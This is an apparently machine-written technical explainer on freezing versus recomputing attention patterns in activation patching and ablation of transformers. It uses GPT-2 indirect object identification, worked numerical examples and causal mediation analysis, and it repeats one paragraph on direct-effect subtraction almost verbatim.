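# Freezing or Recomputing Attention Patterns in Activation Patching and Ablation

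## What are attention patterns, and what does freezing them mean?

Activation patching and ablation are experimental methods for studying how a trained neural network works internally. A researcher alters one internal component while the network processes an input, then measures how much the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations of its parts. Researchers apply them mostly to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models.

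A transformer contains many attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. For each new text, a head computes weights that determine which words it takes information from, and these weights are its attention pattern. After a change in an early layer, heads in later layers may take information from different words than before, and that shift becomes part of the measured effect. The researcher can allow the shift or freeze the attention patterns, which means forcing the later heads to keep the weights they had in the unmodified run.

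### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers influence one another only through it.

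Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. Before each part reads from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used as the example below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

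An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position $i$ should read from position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. A softmax over all positions up to $i$ converts these products into positive weights that sum to one. The weights form the head's attention pattern $A$. The head then averages the values with those weights and writes the result, after one more matrix multiplication, into the residual stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues compress the whole procedure into two formulas, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$:

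$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines a head's query and key weights, and $W_{OV}$ combines its value and output weights. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. The pattern affects the output only through the numbers $A_{ij}$, so one can in principle change either circuit's contribution without changing the other's.

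Attention heads read what earlier components wrote. An earlier component can therefore affect a later head, and it can do so in three ways. In Q-composition it changes the later head's queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys, both of which alter the attention pattern. In V-composition it changes the values, so the head reads from the same tokens as before but moves different content.

### The running example: who gets the drink?

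The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification and traces how GPT-2 small finds the answer. It measures success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences with random names, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

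Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give reasons for preferring the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Components that raise the logits of both names equally cancel out, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so contributions from different components roughly add. They also point out that an edit will look like an improvement even if it only lowers the model's confidence in the wrong name.

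The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, and its main path uses all three kinds of composition. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads supply similar information, and their keys depend on earlier Previous Token Heads (K-composition). At the final token, "to", S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the record of the repeat through their values (V-composition). Their output then enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads at the same token (Q-composition) and steers those heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy whatever they attend to into the prediction.

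### Patching and ablation

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The source run supplies the activation. The base run receives it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three passes through the model: a clean run on a prompt that the model answers correctly, a corrupted run on a similar prompt with a different answer, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation from the clean run. They then report the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

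$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. Here the corrupted prompt is the base, but researchers also patch from corrupted into clean to see what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary.

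Wang and colleagues used the second direction on the S-Inhibition Heads. Their source sentences swapped the roles, as if Mary gave the drink, and they copied only these heads' outputs into the model's runs on the original sentences. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". They recomputed everything after the patch, and the Name Mover Heads then attended to "John" and copied it.

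Ablation removes a component's information instead of exchanging it for specific information from another prompt. Three versions are common:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another, randomly drawn input.

Zero ablation is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the average output of the ablated one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why zero ablation gave them noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same objection, though it uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set, so the choice of that set matters. A head's average output over indirect-object sentences, for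 example, would still encode that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which kept grammatical information but removed information about the repetition.

Resample ablation has the advantage that the model really produces each inserted value, but single draws vary a good deal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, drawing replacements from 15 alternative prompts. They found that the ablated layer's contribution vanished on average but varied substantially from one replacement to the next. Some authors reserve the term "resample ablation" for a random draw, while Heimersheim and Nanda use it for any patch from a corrupted prompt into a clean one.

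The choice among these versions of ablation has a large effect on the measured loss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which removes information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts a value that misleads later components. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least. On the indirect object task, for the median component, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. Spoofing could act through attention patterns, since an unusual value in a later head's queries or keys can make that head attend to tokens it would otherwise ignore. Any comparison of frozen and recomputed patterns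 should therefore use the same ablation method for both.

### Where freezing comes from

Elhage and colleagues introduced freezing as a thought experiment, to justify studying the QK and OV circuits separately. Run the model once and record every head's attention pattern. Run it again on the same text, but replace the patterns with the recorded ones. The output is unchanged, yet the second run has a much simpler structure. For a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits at position $i$ are

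$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ encodes the token at position $j$, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and $h$ runs over the heads. In an ordinary run the weights $A^h_{ij}$ themselves depend on the tokens. Once they are recorded constants, the logits become a linear function of the tokens: the contributions of the individual tokens simply add up. With a second layer the formula gains terms for pairs of heads, whose combined pattern is the matrix product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and these terms are linear for the same reason.

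Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in an ablation that measured how much a two-layer model relied on V-composition. They recorded all the patterns, then ran the model with those patterns forced and the heads' outputs replaced by zeros, saving what each head would have written. In each later run they forced the same patterns and inserted the outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. The change in the model's loss between runs measured the contribution of the longer paths, and paths through two heads contributed little. They warn that this method doesn't measure Q- and K-composition, because the forced patterns already contain the effects of both. The same model relied heavily on K-composition for its induction heads, which repeat earlier sequences of the text.

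For a single head, one can write down exactly what freezing discards. Suppose an edit upstream changes the residual stream from $x_j$ to $x_j + \delta_j$, and the recomputed weights would be $A'_{ij}$. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the change in the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\,\delta_j \;+\; \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_{OV}\,(x_j + \delta_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the altered content that the head moves with its old attention weights. The right-hand sum comes from the change in those weights. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the first sum and sets the second to zero.

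Freezing attention patterns originated in attention-only models. In full-size models, layer normalisation and MLPs still respond nonlinearly to an edit when the patterns are frozen. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its size, which changes with the vector. MLPs use activation functions that bend or gate their inputs, and they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

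*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows what must be frozen besides attention patterns to make a model linear. Working with open-weight models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, Golden treated the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function as constants when computing derivatives. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of around one in a million, but only for the exact input at which he computed it. It failed even for nearby inputs, so a linear map of this kind describes one run and does not predict what happens after an edit.

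### Four levels of holding things fixed

Experimenters can freeze more than attention patterns, and published experiments fall into roughly four levels by how much they freeze. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the default, in which a patch affects every later component. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses this default in models that process images and text together, so all computation after the patched activation runs normally. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies methods that learn which part of an activation to swap, includes runs with the attention weights frozen.

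Wang and colleagues froze more in path patching, their method for tracing an effect along chosen routes. They fixed the entire output of every head except the one under test, and let MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. *Successor Heads* (2023) goes further still. It measures a head's direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding the ablated output there, so the change does not affect any later layer. McGrath and colleagues also fix the final normalisation divisor, which makes the direct effect exactly linear.

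| Level | What the experimenter holds at base-run values | What can still respond to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| All recomputed | Nothing downstream | Attention patterns, values, MLPs, normalisation |
| Patterns frozen | Downstream attention patterns | Values, and so the content that heads move; MLPs; normalisation |
| Head outputs frozen | The whole output of every downstream head | MLPs; normalisation |
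| Everything downstream frozen | All downstream heads and MLPs | The logits, through the edited component's own output; the final normalisation, unless the experimenter fixes it too |

The same edit can give a different number at each level, and papers use "direct effect" for more than one of these levels. Wang and colleagues allow a direct path to run through MLPs, while McGrath and colleagues do not.

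In the indirect object circuit, for example, if we edit the S-Inhibition Heads at the final token and recompute everything, the Name Movers can shift their attention from "Mary" to "John". If we freeze the Name Movers' patterns, they keep reading from "Mary", where the edit doesn't affect the residual stream because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Freezing the Name Movers' outputs as well would have almost no further effect.

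When patterns are frozen, an edit to the Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" can still reach the final token. The S-Inhibition Heads read from the second "John" and carry the altered values there, but the Name Movers' attention weights are fixed, so the change cannot redirect their attention. If the experimenter freezes head outputs instead, the edit cannot leave the second "John". MLPs at that position may respond, but only attention heads move information between positions, so the logits for the next word do not change.

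## Why does the same intervention give different effect sizes?

An upstream edit can change an attention head's weights, its values or both. When both change, their separate effects do not add up to the total effect, so the effect measured with a frozen pattern does not depend only on how far the attention would have shifted. A single head that reads from two tokens is enough to show this numerically. The same arithmetic explains how one ablation in a whole network can have four different effect sizes.

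### One head, two tokens

Take a head at the last token of a prompt and measure its effect by the logit difference. Let $A$ be its attention weights, one for each token it can read. Let $V$ hold one number per token: the amount by which the head would raise the logit difference if it read from that token alone. The head's contribution is each weight times its value, summed over the tokens, or $AV$ for short. If an edit changes the weights by $\Delta A$ and the values by $\Delta V$, multiplying out $(A + \Delta A)(V + \Delta V)$ and subtracting $AV$ leaves

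$$\Delta(AV) = (\Delta A)V + A(\Delta V) + (\Delta A)(\Delta V)$$

If an edit changes a head's attention weights $A$ by $\Delta A$ and its values $V$ by $\Delta V$, then the weighted sum $AV$ changes by exactly $A(\Delta V) + (\Delta A)V + (\Delta A)(\Delta V)$, however large the edit is. Freezing the pattern leaves only the first term, while recomputing it includes all three. The second term is the effect of changing the weights on the old values. The third is the interaction, and a token contributes to it only if the edit changes both its weight and its value.

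Suppose the head's attention scores for the two tokens, before the softmax, are 2 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values are 3 and −1, so the head contributes 2.52. An edit upstream lowers the scores to 0 and 0, which makes the weights equal, and lowers the first token's value to 1. The head now contributes nothing. An experimenter who can set weights and values separately has four possible runs:

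| | Original values (3, −1) | Edited values (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern (0.88, 0.12) | 2.52 | 0.76 |
| Edited pattern (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each effect size is a difference between two cells. Recomputing everything takes the head from 2.52 to 0, an effect of −2.52. Freezing the original pattern gives an effect of −1.76, and changing only the pattern gives −1.52. These two partial effects sum to −3.28, and adding the interaction of +0.76 gives the full effect of −2.52.

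The partial effects add up to more than the full effect because they count some of the same loss twice. With the pattern frozen, the token's 2-unit loss of value is weighted by 0.88, although the recomputed weight would be 0.50. With only the pattern changed, attention moves away from a token whose value is still 3, although the edit reduces that value to 1.

*Whose Effect Is It?* defines the share of the effect that runs through attention as the part that disappears when the experimenter freezes every downstream pattern. Here it is 0.76 out of 2.52, or 30%. Transplanting the new pattern into the otherwise unedited run would instead give 1.52, or 60%. The two figures differ because the attention weights and the values interact, and only a convention can assign that interaction to one of them.

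The effect size also depends on which run the frozen pattern comes from, normally the base run. If the experimenter instead forces the edited run's pattern (0.50, 0.50), both with and without the change in values, the effect is −1.00. The experimenter has to force the pattern in both runs. The edited run already has this pattern, so forcing it only there changes nothing, and the comparison gives the total effect.

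Reversing the direction of patching also changes the effect size, even when both experiments follow the base-run rule. We call the run with a contribution of 2.52 clean and the run with a contribution of 0 corrupted. Patching corrupted values into the clean run, with the clean pattern frozen, lowers the contribution by 1.76. Patching clean values into the corrupted run, with the corrupted pattern frozen, raises it by only 1.00.

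Freezing can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the edit flattens the pattern as before but also raises the first token's value from 3 to 5. The head's contribution rises by 1.76 if the pattern is frozen, but falls by 0.52, from 2.52 to 2.00, if everything is recomputed, because the recomputed pattern gives the first token a weight of only 0.50.

Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. According to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, it can score every activation in a model from two forward passes and one backward pass, and it works decently for small activations such as a head's output but badly for large ones such as the whole residual stream. If the scores and values in the example depend linearly on the patched activation, the gradient estimate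 keeps $A(\Delta V)$ exactly, replaces $(\Delta A)V$ with a linear approximation and drops the interaction. This gives −1.76 − 0.84 = −2.60, which is close to the true effect of −2.52 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The linear approximation makes the estimate 0.68 too high, and dropping the interaction makes it 0.76 too low.

The gradient estimate becomes much less accurate when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. With starting scores of 10 and 0 instead of 2 and 0, the gradient predicts that the first token's weight will fall by about 0.0005, while the true fall is 0.5. Elhage and colleagues warned of this problem for induction heads, whose saturated softmax leaves only a small gradient on the keys. For such a head, a gradient estimate gives nearly the same result as a frozen-pattern experiment, even if the researcher didn't intend to freeze the pattern.

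### One ablation, four losses

In a small example network, head $h$ writes at the final position and adds 2 to the logit of the correct name. An MLP that reads only $h$'s output adds 1 more. A later head $g$ at the same position attends to the name, the first token of the prompt and the final position itself, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its values there are 4, 0 and 5, so it contributes 2.4 + 0 + 1 = 3.4. The value of 5 at the final position comes entirely from $h$'s output.

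Zero ablation of $h$ changes $g$ in two ways. The value at the final position falls from 5 to 0 (V-composition). The queries of $g$ also depended on $h$, so its attention shifts from the name to the first token, leaving weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 (Q-composition). As a result, $g$ contributes only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Elhage and colleagues observed similar behavior in real heads, which sometimes attend to a token with a small value vector when nothing in the text matches their queries.

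The influence of $h$ on the logit therefore travels by four routes, and each freezing convention leaves a different set of them open:

| Route from $h$ to the logit | Everything downstream frozen | Head outputs frozen | Patterns frozen | All recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the logit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through the MLP | closed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through the values of $g$: 0.2 × 5 | closed | closed | 1 | 1 |
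| Through the pattern of $g$: (0.6 − 0.2) × 4 | closed | closed | closed | 1.6 |
| **Measured loss** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5.6** |

The ablation is the same in every column, but the loss with everything recomputed is almost three times the loss with everything frozen. Two setups can also give the same loss for different reasons. Freezing the patterns and the MLP while letting the values of $g$ respond gives a loss of 2 + 1 = 3, and so does freezing the head outputs. The extra 1 comes from $g$ in the first setup and from the MLP in the second.

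The routes add up here because the example has no interaction. The edit changes only one of $g$'s values, at the final position, and $g$ gives that position a weight of 0.2 both before and after. Suppose the ablation moved the weights to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The total loss would still be 5.6, since the final position contributes nothing to $g$'s output once $h$ is ablated. The loss would still be 4 with $g$'s pattern frozen at the base run's weights. It would be 5 if both runs used the ablated run's weights, because $g$ would read the lost content with twice the weight.

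An edit's position limits how much interaction it can cause. A head that writes at the final position cannot change what later heads read from earlier positions, such as the name or the first token. An edit at an early token can alter values at every later position, and a later head can also shift its attention among those positions. Frozen and recomputed results can therefore differ in more complicated ways when the edit is early in the text.

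Recomputing can also make the loss smaller, as happens in self-repair. If $g$ had responded to the ablation by attending more to the name, with weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the recomputed loss would be 3.2, less than the 4 measured with frozen patterns.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists face the same problem with treatments that act in more than one way. Causal mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is the mediator, and the effect of the drug alone depends on what one assumes about the aspirin.

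Write $Y$ for the outcome, $x^*$ for the situation without the treatment and $x$ for the situation with it. $Z_{x^*}$ is the value that the mediator takes without the treatment, and $Z_x$ is its value with the treatment. To apply the definitions to attention, let the treatment be the edit to a component, the mediator the attention patterns downstream, and the outcome the logit difference. Each definition then corresponds to an experiment, with these results for the head with two tokens:

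| Effect | Definition | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$ | Make the edit and recompute everything | −2.52 |
| Natural direct | $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$ | Make the edit and force the base run's patterns | −1.76 |
| Natural indirect | $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$ | Leave out the edit and force the edited run's patterns | −1.52 |
| Controlled direct, at pattern $z$ | $Y_{x,\,z} - Y_{x^*,\,z}$ | Force a chosen pattern $z$ with and without the edit | −2 to 0, depending on $z$ |

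The usual frozen-pattern run estimates a natural direct effect, in which the mediator (here, the attention pattern) keeps the value it would have had without the intervention. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at a value the experimenter picks. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. Similarly, if a head gives no weight to a token until the edit redirects its attention, freezing the base pattern prevents the edit's changes at that token from affecting the head's output.

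The indirect effect has no controlled version because, as Pearl points out, holding variables constant can block the paths that run through them but not the direct path. The natural indirect effect is instead defined by withholding the treatment and giving the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. In a transformer, this means copying the attention patterns from the edited run into an otherwise unedited run.

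Researchers who measure natural effects in people also can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a neural network, the experimenter can produce the output under any intervention on the same input, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. All the numbers in the table are exact, and the difficulty is choosing among definitions.

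*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the total effect of one node on another as the sum of its direct and indirect effects. Pearl proves that this holds in linear systems. In general, the total effect of going from $x^*$ to $x$ equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the head above, the reverse change starts from the edited run, where the head contributes 0, and restores the original pattern, which raises the contribution to 0.76. The correct total is therefore −1.76 − 0.76 = −2.52, whereas adding the direct and indirect effects would give −3.28.

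*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and can attack the disease only together with them. The drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero, but its total effect is not. The same can happen in an attention head. Suppose two tokens both have value 0 and the head attends only to the first. An edit changes the second token's value to 3 and moves all the attention to it, so the total effect is 3. If the pattern is frozen, the effect is zero because the head still attends only to the first token. If only the pattern changes, the effect is also zero because the second token's value is still 0.

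Different fields use different names for these quantities. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces three concepts of direct effect to Robins's early papers and notes that they differ in what it means for the mediator to have "remained unchanged". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a "pure" natural direct effect, with the mediator at its untreated value, from a "total" one, with the mediator at its treated value. In the worked example, using the base run's pattern gives the pure direct effect (−1.76), and using the edited run's pattern gives the total direct effect (−1.00). Both are standard effects.

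The interaction can also be a separate term. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's scheme, which splits the total effect into a controlled direct effect, a pure indirect effect and two interaction terms, one of which depends on an arbitrary reference value for the mediator. If the reference is the base run's pattern, that term is zero and the other three are −1.76, −1.52 and +0.76, the three terms of the product formula. If the reference is equal weights, the controlled direct effect is −1.00 and the reference-dependent interaction is −0.76. The other two terms don't change, and the total is still −2.52.

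Language-model researchers have used attention as a mediator since at least 2020. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". To measure the direct effect, they changed "she" to "he" while holding a head's attention weights at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "she" and gave the head the weights it would have had with "he". In GPT-2 small, setting the weights of 10 heads this way matched the indirect effect of setting those of all 144.

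They also found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. The effects may have added up partly because the treatment changed only the last word of the prompt. The values at all earlier tokens stayed the same, so within any one head, only the attention weight on the last word could interact with a changed value. The result is therefore weak evidence that direct and indirect effects will add up when an edit changes earlier tokens.

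Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give another reason. They prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply the downstream computation curves between the two inputs. Swapping one pronoun for another makes both changes small, so the interaction is small too.

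The interaction matters for ordinary patching as well. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that patching clean activations into a corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run gives that effect plus the interaction. They ranked attention heads by importance in each direction, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task whose paired prompts differ in one word. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the unrelated-names correlation fell to 0.15.

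In these experiments every later component recomputes its output, so the interaction includes the nonlinearity of attention, MLPs and layer normalisation. Freezing attention patterns removes the attention part. In an attention-only model without normalisation, it would remove all of the interaction if every run used the same recorded patterns. If each direction of patching uses the patterns of its own base run, the gap between 1.76 and 1.00 can reappear.

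The choice of treatment is another source of ambiguity. In the table above, the treatment is an edit to a component. Many papers instead treat the change of prompt as the treatment and the component as the mediator. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the result of patching a node a natural indirect effect, and *Whose Effect Is It?* reserves "total effect" for replacing the whole input. The effect of patching one head with everything recomputed can thus be described either as the total effect of the head's change or as the indirect effect of the prompt's change through that head.

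### What counts as a direct effect

Pearl extends the definitions to any chosen set of paths. To measure a path-specific effect, one feeds the treated value into the chosen connections and the untreated value into all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their form of path patching computes exactly this quantity for a neural network. Each column of the table for $h$ and $g$ is therefore a path-specific effect, and papers call at least three of them a "direct effect".

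Direct logit attribution uses the narrowest set: the single path from a component's output straight to the logits. Since the final residual stream is a sum, the logit difference splits into one term for each component if one treats the divisor $\sigma$ of the final layer normalisation as a constant:

$$LD = \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $o_c$ is component $c$'s output at the final position with its mean subtracted, $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix, and $b$ is a constant. Computing this quantity requires only an ordinary run of the model, with no intervention. Elhage and colleagues computed an early form of it, the "logit effect", when they applied the unembedding to an induction head's output to see which next token it favoured.

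The term for a component equals the loss from zero-ablating it while holding everything downstream, including the normalisation divisor, at base-run values. For $h$ that is 2. A head that writes only at an earlier position scores zero, because the model reads the next word's logits from the final position alone. The constant $b$ can be large. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is a third of the total logit difference in his example. He adds that this bias cancels when averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

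*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) isolates the same path by patching just before the final layer normalisation, so the normalisation's divisor can still change. If removing $h$'s output lowers the divisor by 10%, the other contributions grow from 4.4 to 4.9 in total, and the direct loss is about 1.5 instead of 2. The paper then calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so the result combines the natural indirect effect with the interaction. In the two-token example, the same subtraction gives −0.76, half the natural indirect effect of −1.52.

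If removing $h$'s output lowers the divisor by 10%, the other contributions grow from 4.4 to 4.9 in total, and the direct loss is about 1.5 instead of 2. The paper subtracts the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect, so its result combines the natural indirect effect with the interaction. In the two-token example, the same subtraction gives −0.76, half the natural indirect effect of −1.52.

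Wang and colleagues' version of path patching leaves paths through MLPs open and gives an effect of 3 for $h$. The result depends on which components the experimenter freezes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines path patching with an explicit set of frozen variables and notes that simpler experiments leave this set empty. If nothing were frozen and the logits were the receiver, path patching $h$ would be the same as ordinary patching, and the effect would be 5.6.

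Under frozen patterns, the natural direct effect also includes paths through the values of later heads, so $h$ scores 4. An early head with zero direct logit attribution can therefore have a large direct effect under frozen patterns if later heads already attend to the position where it writes. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not depend on changes in where later heads attend.

### An ablation that targets V-composition

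The ablation in which Elhage and colleagues forced recorded patterns follows the same accounting by paths. They called two heads linked by V-composition a virtual attention head. No single activation holds its output, so there is nothing to set to zero. Their algorithm removes it by limiting how many heads a path can pass through. For an attention-only model with two layers it takes four runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
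2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Every head reads only token embeddings, and only the direct path from the embeddings reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Force the patterns again and add the outputs saved in run 2. The logits now contain the direct path and the contribution of each head acting alone. Second-layer heads now read what first-layer heads wrote, so save the new outputs of all heads. Record the loss.
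4. Force the patterns and add the outputs saved in run 3. These include the paths through two heads, and the loss is that of the full model.

The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the gain from single heads, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 is the gain from V-composition. Each additional layer in the model requires one more run.

In the small network, the algorithm credits the effect of Q-composition to $g$ alone, although it took both heads. We leave out the MLP, which the algorithm does not cover, and track the logit instead of the loss. In run 2, neither head contributes. In run 3, $h$ adds 2 and $g$ adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, for a total of 4.4. Run 4 adds the 0.2 × 5 = 1 that $g$ reads from $h$'s output, for a total of 5.4. The 0.6 in run 3 is $g$'s recorded attention weight on the name. If $g$ had computed its own pattern without $h$, that weight would have been 0.2 and $g$ would have added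 only 0.8. The other 1.6 depended on $h$ steering $g$ towards the name, but the algorithm counts it as part of $g$'s contribution.

Elhage and colleagues focused on the direct path and single heads in their two-layer model because paths through two heads contributed so little. A further split by layer pointed to the second-layer heads.

Elhage and colleagues first suspected that V-composition was unimportant from a diagram of composition scores, which compare the weight matrices of pairs of heads. They later found that a software bug had distorted the diagram. The corrected version shows more composition. For example, two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that diagram, so the ablation result is still valid. But that result applies to one small model without MLPs, and they speculated that virtual attention heads might matter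 much more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

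## What does a path-patching result mean when attention is held fixed?

Path patching measures how much one component, the sender, affects the output along chosen routes to one or more receivers. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect object circuit backwards from the logits. Their method holds attention fixed between the sender and the receiver, then recomputes it after the receiver. The choice of receiver therefore affects how much of a path-patching result comes from changed attention.

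### Four passes through the model

The method needs a base sentence, which poses the indirect-object problem, and a source sentence built from the same template with three unrelated names. The sender is one attention head. The receivers are the queries, keys or values of chosen later heads, or else the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The model runs four times:

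1. Run the source sentence and record every activation.
2. Run the base sentence and record every activation.
3. Run the base sentence again with the sender's output taken from pass 1 and every other head's output forced to its value from pass 2. Let MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the queries, keys, values or final state that the receivers would now have.
4. Run the base sentence once more with the sender back at its own value. Write the saved activations into the receivers and recompute everything after them.

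The result is the change in logit difference between pass 4 and the unmodified run, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Pass 3 freezes whole head outputs, not just attention patterns, so the sender can affect the receiver only directly through the residual stream or through MLPs. Pass 4 freezes nothing after the receivers, so a head that gets new queries or keys computes a new attention pattern, and later heads then compute new patterns and values too.

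When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass 4 recomputes only the last layer normalisation and the unembedding. No attention pattern after the sender changes in response to the patch at any stage. But pass 3 copies the sender's output from the source run, so the copied vector reflects what the sender attended to in that run.

Patching several receivers at once also leaves out some interactions between them. If heads in layers 9 and 10 both receive new queries, the layer-10 head uses queries saved beforehand, which don't reflect the change in the layer-9 head's output. Wang and colleagues knew that later heads in some groups depend on earlier ones, so when they needed those interactions, they used ordinary activation patching and recomputed the rest of the model.

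### Heads that write the answer and heads that steer attention

Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads, the Name Movers, support the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two work against the right name. Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Movers and speculate that they limit the loss when the model makes a mistake.

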